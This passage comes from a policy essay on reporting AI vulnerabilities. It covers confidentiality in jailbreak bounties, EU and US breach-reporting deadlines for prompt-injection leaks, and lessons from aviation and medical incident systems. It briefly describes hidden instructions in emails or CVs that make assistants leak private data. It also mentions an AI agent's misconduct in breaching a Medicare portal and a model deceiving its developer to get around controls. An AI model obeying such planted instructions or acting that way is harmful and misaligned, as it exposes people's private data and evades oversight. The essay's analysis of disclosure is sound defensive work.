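Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Anyone can paste a working jailbreak into a chat window, and a detailed answer about a pathogen is dangerous wherever it came from. If the test questions leaked, people could prepare for them, and the programme would no longer show whether a jailbreak was universal. Even a "resolved" jailbreak may help an attacker, since a small change of wording can get past a narrow fix and the original may still work on another company's model.

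These are reasons to keep prompts and outputs secret, perhaps permanently, but they don't explain why a finder can't reveal that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. If the jailbreak still works on another company's model, that company most needs to see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that leaks are a serious risk, but think the present agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

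People who stay out of the programmes because they dislike the terms give up the reward and have few other ways to report a biology jailbreak. Katie Moussouris asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment isn't certain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a Hacker News commenter who was interested in this kind of work but called the agreement "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many capable people the terms put off. But according to the essay, Anthropic itself has warned that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels. Terms that drive finders away add to that risk.

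Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can receive reports of dangerous jailbreaks without a confidentiality agreement. The programme doesn't pay for reports, so Anthropic has less to offer in return for silence.

Pressure from the US government over Fable 5 may explain why that programme is so open, but there is also a good reason to treat biology more strictly. Anthropic argues that publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. A hospital can install a software patch within days, but it can't protect against a new pathogen that quickly. This justifies tighter secrecy about what the model said, but not stopping a finder from warning another AI developer, which can repair its own safeguards.

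### Do companies prefer not to know?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps companies from answering reports. In 2024, legal scholars made the narrower argument that such fear could discourage developers from recording the risks of their models.

The evidence for that further step is indirect. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not how it treats reports, which it invites through several programmes. The unanswered email to SpaceXAI is a better example of the behaviour, but nobody outside the company knows why it went unanswered.

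Staying silent would also be a poor legal strategy for a company. The finder has a copy of her email and, in the SpaceXAI case, an automated reply that proves it arrived. A court could ask what a reasonable company would have known, and ignoring a detailed warning might look worse than investigating it and deciding that the risk was small. Liability could even push companies to answer quickly and keep a record of the repair.

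The incentive is more believable when a company is deciding whether to set up a reporting channel. Without one, it receives fewer warnings that it might have to explain later. The best evidence that companies think this way would be internal legal advice, which might come out in a lawsuit. Researchers could also compare how companies respond to reports before and after a change in liability law. Without such evidence, understaffing explains an unanswered email at least as well as this incentive does.

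### A narrower agreement

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep confidentiality agreements but limit what they cover. Harmful outputs and full prompts would stay secret. The finder could describe her work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. She could tell government bodies and other affected developers before then.

Under such an agreement, a researcher might publish that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions, that she reported it in March, and that it still worked in June. Policymakers could learn how well the safeguards held up and how quickly the company reacted. An attacker would learn only that a jailbreak had existed, which most attackers already assume.

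Deciding what counts as general terms is hard. One sentence is enough to describe the trick that made ChatGPT recite its training data, and anyone who reads it can try it. The agreement should therefore list what the finder may reveal, such as the product, the dates, the kind of harm and whether a fix exists, and leave out the technique by default. The confidentiality period should start on the day the finder sends the report. If it started when the company confirmed the flaw, the company could prolong it by not replying.

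The exception for other developers has to include the prompt itself, because they can't test their models without it. They should then have to keep it as secret as the first company does.

Confidentiality agreements need one more exception for data leaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, written for jailbreaks, would let a finder tell governments and developers immediately. A finder whose testing shows that an assistant has been giving out a hospital's records should also be free to tell the hospital without the developer's permission.

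## When the law requires a report to authorities or to the people affected

Reporting laws mostly apply to companies, and only after somebody has used a flaw or suffered harm from it. If a researcher proves a leak with invented data and the developer fixes it before an attacker finds it, European and American law usually doesn't require a report to anyone. EchoLeak seems to be such a case. Microsoft said the leak hadn't affected any customers, and if that's right, none of the laws in this table would have required a report, even if all of them had been in force.

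| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Data-protection authority | 72 hours |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
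| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe incident | National security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
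| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A similar list of incidents | A state office | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

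China is the main exception. Since September 2021 it has required companies to report a flaw in a network product to its industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.

None of the laws in the table requires the finder to report anything, although data-protection law may apply to her if she has kept other people's data.

### Breaches of personal data

The GDPR is the law most likely to apply when a prompt exploit leaks data. It defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. The attacker's method doesn't matter, so an email with hidden instructions that make an assistant send out a client's letter counts as a breach, just as a stolen laptop would. A weakness that nobody has used isn't a breach, and neither is a test on the researcher's own account with invented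 documents.

The duty to report falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A law firm is the controller of its mail. The assistant's developer normally handles the mail on the firm's behalf, so it is a processor and only has to tell the controller, without undue delay. This is awkward for AI products because the firm has to report within 72 hours but the developer has the logs. When people use a chatbot privately, the developer is usually the controller and has to report the breach itself.

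The 72 hours include weekends and run from the moment the controller becomes aware of the breach. Under Guidelines 9/2022 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly before reaching that point, and it can send the details in stages. A controller that hears of the breach from its processor becomes aware at that point.

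If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must tell them as well, unless the data was encrypted or the controller has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely. A developer's server-side fix wouldn't normally be enough, because the documents have already left the system.

A phone number that a model outputs from its training data is harder to classify. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and included the likelihood of extracting that data through prompts in the test for anonymity. Giving the number to a stranger could therefore be an unauthorised disclosure, with the developer as controller. The developer could reply that the model adds little risk because the number was already on a public web page, which is a good argument unless the person took the page down years ago.

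The EU may soon loosen these rules. Under the position that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on 21 October, controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach to the authority, and would report only breaches likely to create a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The EU's data-protection bodies supported both changes in February, Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports. But the European Parliament hadn't adopted a position by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and EU leaders' target is the end of 2027. The deadline remains 72 hours until the rules change.

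### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's security law for software and connected devices. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that becomes aware of a severe incident or a flaw that attackers are using must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a corrective measure is available. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month, which ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* counts from the 72-hour notification.

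Under the law, a flaw is "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it. The recitals exclude flaws that people discover through good-faith testing, so the researcher's own successful attacks on the office assistant don't count. An incident is severe if it harms the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or lets malicious code in.

A jailbreak that exposes no data will rarely meet either test. The recitals describe active exploitation as a security breach that affects the manufacturer's users or other people, and a person who gets a chatbot to explain lock-picking has not breached anyone else's security.

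Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA runs. The report goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the company has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT then forwards it to the CSIRTs of every other member state where the product is on sale.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users and explain how to protect themselves. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, notes that this notice has no strict deadline and no set form. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT can tell users itself. Reports to the authorities usually stay confidential, so the CRA does little to stop a manufacturer from staying publicly silent about an exploit it has fixed.

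The Commission's guidance of July 2026 follows the GDPR guidelines in interpreting the word "aware". The time runs from when an initial assessment gives the company a reasonable degree of certainty. The information can come from any source, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* gives a customer's complaint and a media report as examples. The platform opened without a field for recording when a company became aware that attackers were using a flaw. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) concludes that companies will have to prove this from their own records.

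From December 2027, manufacturers may not put products on the EU market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to an assessment of the risk. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) counts a flaw as potentially "known" once a researcher has reported it privately, though it gives the company a limited time to check. A developer that ignores such a report and then releases a new product with the same flaw may have broken the law, even if nobody has used the flaw.

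### When a cloud service counts as a product

The CRA covers products, and an AI assistant that runs on somebody else's servers may not be one. Under the guidance, this depends mainly on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application reached only through a browser isn't, unless it supports the functions of a product.

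The exception matters a great deal for AI. An installed app brings its manufacturer's servers with it if the processing happens at a distance, if the app couldn't perform one of its functions without them, and if the manufacturer designed the server software or had it made to order. Recital 11 of the Act, which OSADL (2025), an open-source industry association, quotes, gives the example of a mobile app that needs a service developed by the same company. A chatbot's phone app is almost useless without the model behind it. The results for the main kinds of AI product are probably these:

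| How people use the AI | Does the CRA apply? |
|---|---|
| Only through a browser | Generally no |
| Through a phone or desktop app from the same developer | Yes, including the servers the app needs |
| Through a browser extension | Yes |
| Through a shop's own app, with a rented chatbot inside | Yes for the app; the rented service counts as a component |
| Through an API, with no installed software from the developer | Generally no |

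The fourth row follows an example in the Commission's March draft, in which a bank builds another company's support chat into its app. The chat service isn't fully part of the bank's product because the bank didn't design it, but the bank must treat it like a bought-in component and guard against its risks. The bank must report a flaw in such a component if attackers use it against the bank's customers, but reporting is voluntary if they have used it only in other companies' products.

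From December 2027 the bank must also tell the component's maker about the flaw. Under the July guidance, it should use the maker's disclosure process if there is one, so a deployer could end up reporting a flaw to the same security address that researchers use.

The largest developers offer phone apps, so most of their assistants' leaks could fall under the CRA. A smaller company that sells the same kind of assistant only through a browser could have an identical leak and not have to report it under the CRA. The duty is less clear when an assistant is available in both forms and the attacker has used the flaw only against people in the browser. The faulty server code is part of the product, but the attacker hasn't targeted anyone using the app. A cautious developer would report the flaw, since the next victim may well be an app user.

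DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that purely remote services outside the CRA may still come under NIS2, the EU's security law for important services, or DORA, its counterpart for finance. NIS2 has its own 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines for significant incidents at the organisations it covers.

The guidance isn't binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes its wording as final but awaiting formal adoption in all the EU's languages. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Commission may later issue guidance on how the CRA fits with the AI Act; for now, developers have to work out the overlap themselves.

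### Laws written for AI

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A general office assistant normally isn't high-risk, so the article normally doesn't apply when one leaks data. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

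Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak could qualify under the last of these. If a hidden line in one applicant's CV made a hiring tool send out every other applicant's file, the tool's provider would have good reason to report it. The provider would have 15 days to do so after becoming aware of the incident. An organisation using the tool would have to tell the provider and the authority immediately after identifying the incident.

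This is mostly hypothetical for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Under the political agreement behind the amendment, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until the rules that define a high-risk system take effect. The Commission released draft guidance on the article for comment in September 2025, and companies preparing for 2027 should treat it as provisional.

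A different duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based largely on the computing power used in training. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and 15 days to report a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

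Whether a data leak reaches that level is a matter of judgement. A leak of thousands of medical records probably would. A leak of one firm's documents through a badly designed link is more doubtful, partly because the fault may lie in the product around the model rather than in the model.

The two American laws don't reach ordinary leaks at all. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

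- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

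An assistant could leak every file in a hospital without meeting any of these criteria. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to closely match California's law, has the same gap. A jailbreak could in principle lead to a catastrophe that must be reported under either law, but the report would be about the catastrophe rather than the jailbreak.

Federal law hasn't displaced these state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and as of autumn 2026 Congress hadn't enacted any of the proposals to override such laws.

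In the United States, leaks fall under older laws. Every state requires companies to tell residents about certain data breaches, and since January 2026 California has required them to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach. These state laws cover fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. In California, a name is covered only when it is exposed with something like a Social Security number, medical information or a bank login, so a company may not have to notify someone whose name and home address its chatbot gave to a stranger. Federal health-privacy rules cover a broader range of patient data, but give hospitals up to 60 days to notify patients.

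### One leak and all its deadlines

Suppose a law firm in Dublin uses the office assistant. The developer also has its European base in Dublin and supplies the assistant as a phone app and in the browser. On day 0 the researcher reports the hidden email, which she has tested with invented documents. At noon on day 3 the developer's engineers confirm from their logs that somebody sent the firm a similar email three weeks earlier and that forty real documents left the firm. The developer tells the firm at once. The fix is ready on day 10.

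| Day | Developer | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Investigates; owes no report | Doesn't know yet |
| 3 | Tells the firm without undue delay (GDPR) | Becomes aware of the breach |
| 4, noon | Early warning due (CRA) | |
| 6, noon | Full notification due (CRA) | Report to the data-protection authority due (GDPR) |
| Soon after 3, with no fixed date | Tells affected users how to protect themselves (CRA) | Tells clients at high risk (GDPR) |
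| 10 | Fix available | |
| 24 | Final report due (CRA) | |

If day 3 is a Friday, the developer's early warning is due on Saturday and the firm's report on Monday, so both organisations need somebody who can decide over a weekend. The Council's proposal would move the firm's deadline to noon on day 7. The firm would still have to report, since exposing confidential letters from forty files is likely to create a high risk for somebody.

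The developer's final report could be due before day 24. ENISA's form has a field for the date when a "corrective or mitigating" measure became available. If the developer switches off outside images on day 4 while its engineers work on a full repair, an authority might count 14 days from then and expect the report on day 18. It would be unfortunate if the developer delayed a temporary block to avoid the earlier deadline. A developer that isn't sure which date counts should ask the CSIRT.

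If the documents included a Californian client's medical information, the firm would also have to tell that client by day 33. If the developer had signed the AI code of practice and judged this to be a serious incident affecting fundamental rights, it would report to the AI Office by day 18. Neither company would have to report the incident under Article 73, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The firm's deadlines all depend on when the developer tells it. If the developer waited until the fix was ready on day 10, the firm's report wouldn't be due until day 13, and its clients would have lost a week in which they could have changed passwords or warned the other side in a negotiation. The firm would have broken no rule, though the developer probably would have breached its duty to notify the firm "without undue delay", a standard that is harder to enforce than a fixed number of hours. To prevent such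 a delay, a deployer can require in its contract that the developer report suspected misuse within, say, 24 hours.

They also depend on how long the developer keeps its logs. The misuse in this example was three weeks old. If the developer had deleted its logs after 14 days, its engineers would have found nothing, neither company would have become aware of a breach, and none of the dates in the table after day 0 would apply. A developer that searches more thoroughly or keeps better records can therefore have more legal duties than one that doesn't.

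The law partly corrects for this. The GDPR requires appropriate security, which includes being able to notice a breach, and the Commission's draft guidance stresses investigating quickly. But Addleshaw Goddard observes that the CRA doesn't make manufacturers search their older products for signs of exploitation. It would help to require searching the logs whenever a credible report shows that private data can leak from a product.

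### Short deadlines and their costs

The people responsible for data can go months without being told of a breach. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government heard of it only in September. The breach was due to the agent's misconduct, not a prompt exploit. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

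A 72-hour deadline starts only when a company learns of a breach, so the gap between the breach and the notice doesn't by itself show how much time a deadline would have saved. But until the government knew about the breach, it couldn't check its own systems for other damage or decide whether to close the portal. A hospital whose assistant has leaked data through a hidden email likewise can't look for other damage or decide whether to shut the assistant down until it knows about the leak.

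The EU's form allows for the usual objection to a 24-hour deadline, which is that nobody knows much by then. According to ENISA's (2026) guide to the form's fields, the early warning needs little more than the type of event, a title and summary, the product and version, and the countries where it is on sale. The developer must explain how the exploit works and what users can do only at 72 hours, and a full description of severity and impact can wait for the final report. A developer could write the early warning in half an hour, but an authority that received fifty on the same day would have little information for ranking them.

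The form fits prompt exploits less well than ordinary bugs. It has a field for every affected version, release or firmware revision, but a hosted assistant may change several times between the attack and the report with no version number visible to customers. The form also has no field for how often the exploit works. A developer should put the success rate and the tools the assistant could access in the free-text description, which allows 4,000 characters.

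DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *Digital omnibus* (2026) that the different laws' deadlines force companies to file updates too early. It calls for one portal and one template for six sets of EU rules, including the CRA and the AI Act. In the Dublin example, two companies would send reports about the same forty documents to different authorities, in different formats, while their staff were still working out what had happened. A shared template would save effort without weakening anyone's protection. The EU Council supports more harmonised forms but wants a national portal in each country instead of a single European one, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

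Short deadlines can also produce too many reports, because a company that isn't sure will report to be safe. That is the main argument for raising the GDPR's threshold to high risk. A thousand notices about misaddressed letters distract an authority with a small staff from the few cases that matter.

But a higher threshold would work badly for AI products. Suppose a hidden calendar invitation leaks the meeting titles of 300 small companies that use the same assistant. Each company, judging only its own loss, decides that the risk isn't high and reports nothing. The data-protection authority would then receive no reports that could reveal that one flaw had affected all 300. The CRA report would fill this gap if the assistant came with an app, but nothing would if it ran only in a browser. One solution would be to keep the lower threshold for breaches that start with a supplier and let the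 supplier file one report for all its customers.

The most serious drawback is the risk of storing reports of unfixed flaws in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) warns that the EU's store could become "a shopping list for attackers" if it leaked. In the example, the early warning is due on day 4 and the full notification on day 6, both while the exploit still works, which it does until day 10.

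A report about a product sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national teams and ENISA. At the invented leak rate of 2% per recipient, the chance of at least one leak before the fix would be about 43%, compared with 22% for twelve recipients. Security agencies should do far better than that, but even at 0.2% each the chance is about 5%, which is still a concern if hundreds of reports pass through the platform every year.

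Governments may also want to use the flaws. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study of China's two-day rule, found that the industry ministry shares the reports it collects with bodies connected to China's intelligence service. The EU's rule is narrower, since it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. A leak from the EU's reporting platform would spread an existing attack more widely, but it wouldn't make the first attack possible.

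In the EU, the team that first receives a report may delay sending it to the other teams and ENISA. The grounds, set out in a Commission regulation adopted in December 2025, are that the nature of the information justifies a delay, that confidentiality isn't assured, or that the reporting platform is down or an attacker has broken into it. A manufacturer can also ask for restricted handling in its 72-hour notification. According to ENISA's guide, it can do so if attackers have used the flaw only in the country receiving the report, if sharing the report would damage that country's essential interests, or if sharing it would create an imminent high risk.

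That last reason will often apply to a prompt exploit, since the text is easy to reuse. How much harm a delay does depends on what the developer is doing about the exploit. A server-side fix by a developer in Dublin protects customers in every country at once, and a security team in Lisbon can't speed it up. But the team can warn Portuguese hospitals to disconnect the assistant from their mail. Waiting a few days does little harm if the developer has already told its customers to do that, but otherwise the customers get no warning, because the only other people who could warn them don't know about the exploit.

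A developer can also leave the working prompt out of the report. ENISA's form calls for a high-level description of how the known exploit operates. The developer can provide this in a sentence such as "hidden text in an email makes the assistant add private data to a web address".

The order of the CRA's deadlines is harder to defend. Developers must notify authorities within 24 hours but have no fixed deadline for telling the people whose data is leaking. Part of the reason is that a notice to thousands of users is practically public and could attract more attackers before the fix. But the developer in the example knew on day 3 which firm had lost documents and could have told it privately without publicizing the exploit. A 24-hour deadline for telling customers already known to have lost data would require one more message from the developer and let the firm's clients start responding as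 early as possible.

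## Reporting systems in aviation, medicine and other sectors as models for AI

American airlines, like AI companies, must by law report serious failures after they cause harm. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also file more than 100,000 reports a year about problems that could have caused an accident but didn't, and many people want a similar system for AI.

Safety specialists call such an event a near miss. In the office assistant's case, a near miss would be one where the assistant obeyed an attacker's email but a rule about web addresses stopped the files from leaving. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine American industries and cites a hospital study in which 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. If the proportions are similar for AI products, a system that records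 only harm will miss most of the useful evidence.

These are the main American systems that people propose as models:

| System | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | How fast | Protection for the reporter | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation accidents | Aircraft operators | Accidents and certain serious incidents | National Transportation Safety Board | Immediately; written report within 10 days of an accident | The board can't punish anyone | The investigation report |
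| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone, but mostly aviation staff | Unsafe events and hazards | NASA | Within 10 days to qualify for immunity | No names kept; limited immunity | Selected reports without names |
| Medical devices | Makers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; makers also report some malfunctions | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospitals 10 working days | Filing a report isn't an admission of fault | A searchable database |
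| Automated vehicles | Makers and operators | Crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 5 days for the worst crashes, monthly for others | None from enforcement | Crash data |
| Cybersecurity sharing centres | Member companies | Attacks, threats and weaknesses | The centre and its other members | No general deadline | Limits on passing information on; some legal protection | Little |

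### Aviation

When a plane crashes, its operator must tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) at once. The board investigates, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or ground its planes. Wei and Heim think this lack of enforcement power makes companies more willing to cooperate. The board also lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations, which gives them early access to what it learns.

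In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport nearly hit a mountain. In December, TWA Flight 514 flew into the same mountain and all 92 people on board died. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System and notes that United had warned its own pilots after the near miss but had not shared the warning outside the company. An AI developer that fixes a leak without telling its competitors leaves those competitors' users in a similar position, though usually with less at stake.

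The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency decided the programme would work much better if NASA received the reports. NASA, which has extensive aviation expertise but no power over licences, agreed that August, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976.

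A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form, online or on paper. One part of it, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
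4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
6. The analysts remove anything else that could identify a person, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

Except in cases of crime or accident, the FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System or use the report to punish anyone. In 2021 the FAA wrote that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

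A pilot's mistake may also reach the FAA by another route, such as a controller's complaint. The FAA can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
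- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that a pilot filed a report. The protection this offers gives pilots a selfish reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed, and they have to report them before they know whether they'll need it.

Having a body other than the regulator receive reports helps mainly because people are reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that can punish them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that make its own supervision look bad, while an agency with no supervisory role has less reason to avoid them.

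NASA's aviation safety reporting system received 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, put the yearly number at about 126,000. Airlines forward about 85% of these as copies from their own reporting systems. NASA pays about $3 million a year to process the reports, or roughly $24 each. From 1976 to the end of 2023, the system received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

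Some of these alerts prompted fixes. After pilots reported that glare from a solar power plant in the American southwest had temporarily blinded them, NASA sent an alert, mapmakers marked the plant on aviation charts, and the plant changed how it arranged some of its mirrors. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the reports had also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

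These examples show that the system finds hazards and that other people fix them, but not how many accidents it has prevented. The FAA warns against using the reports to measure trends, because NASA doesn't check most of them and many events go unreported. NASA also can't order anyone to repair anything, so an alert helps only if the people who receive it act on it.

### Medical devices and automated vehicles

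Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device makers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central system, because the law requires them to.

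Device makers can report only the problems they hear about. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. A nurse who replaces a faulty pump without reporting it has solved the problem for that patient, but nobody else learns of it. Similarly, someone in a law firm who sees an AI assistant add a strange link to a summary will probably close the window without telling anyone.

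Compulsory reporting also works badly when the rules are vague. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to give NHTSA. The carmakers denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers, and one later recalled its cars for the problems NHTSA had identified.

Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Research found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, and that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Complaints are only a proxy for harm, but this is unusually direct evidence that a reporting duty can protect people whose data companies hold. An AI reporting law would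 need equally careful wording, or a developer could avoid reporting a leak by calling it "model behaviour".

Automated vehicles are the closest comparison to AI products because software makes many of the decisions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or certain driver-assistance systems. The requirement covers systems that were on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, including those that handed control back to the driver just before impact.

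The 2025 revision relaxed these rules. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a person such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to update the report on the tenth day. They now have five days for the first report, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. A 2026 Federal Register notice confirms the five-day limit and a monthly deadline for less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that companies no longer have to file at least one report every month or report a crash that another company has already reported.

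When a shop and the developer of its chatbot's model both report the same data leak, it would be better to link their reports than to discard one as a duplicate. Discarding one saves work but can lose information. The shop knows which customer's address the chatbot revealed, while the developer may know that forty other shops have the same problem. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

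NHTSA publishes the crash data and has had to ask companies for corrections because some had recorded the wrong type of automation. If carmakers can confuse two kinds of driving system, many shops will answer wrongly when a form asks whether their leak was a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Asking what data got out and how would be more reliable.

### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry warn each other through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A hospital that notices a new kind of attack can tell the health industry's centre, which can then warn other hospitals before they are attacked. Members commonly use colour labels to show who may see what they share. Red limits it to the people who received it directly, and other colours allow wider circulation.

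Companies share less information if they think admitting a weakness could lead to a lawsuit or meeting with competitors could break antitrust law. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a court case. A 2015 American law protects some sharing of information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

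The US government has also recreated a council where officials and companies discuss threats to critical infrastructure, but without the liability protection that members of the old one had. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the group's security chief, Errol Weiss, says companies relied on that protection to speak frankly. He represents the companies that would benefit from the protection, but the doctors' answers suggest he's right about its effect.

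Reporting attacks to the government is more complicated. Wei and Heim found that 22 federal agencies had at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them overlapping, which makes the results hard to combine.

### The railway system that few companies joined

The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System on ASRS and chose NASA to run it. Wei and Heim report that by 2022 only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined, and that some had withdrawn because they thought it didn't work. In a 2025 filing, NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year. It gave the same processing cost for each programme, about $3 million, or about $750 per rail report.

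Wei and Heim attribute the railway system's failure to a lack of industry support. The FAA, by contrast, involved airlines and unions early in designing its own system. The legal arrangements probably matter as well. The FAA protects pilots regardless of who employs them, whereas railway workers are protected only if their railroad has signed an agreement with the regulator.

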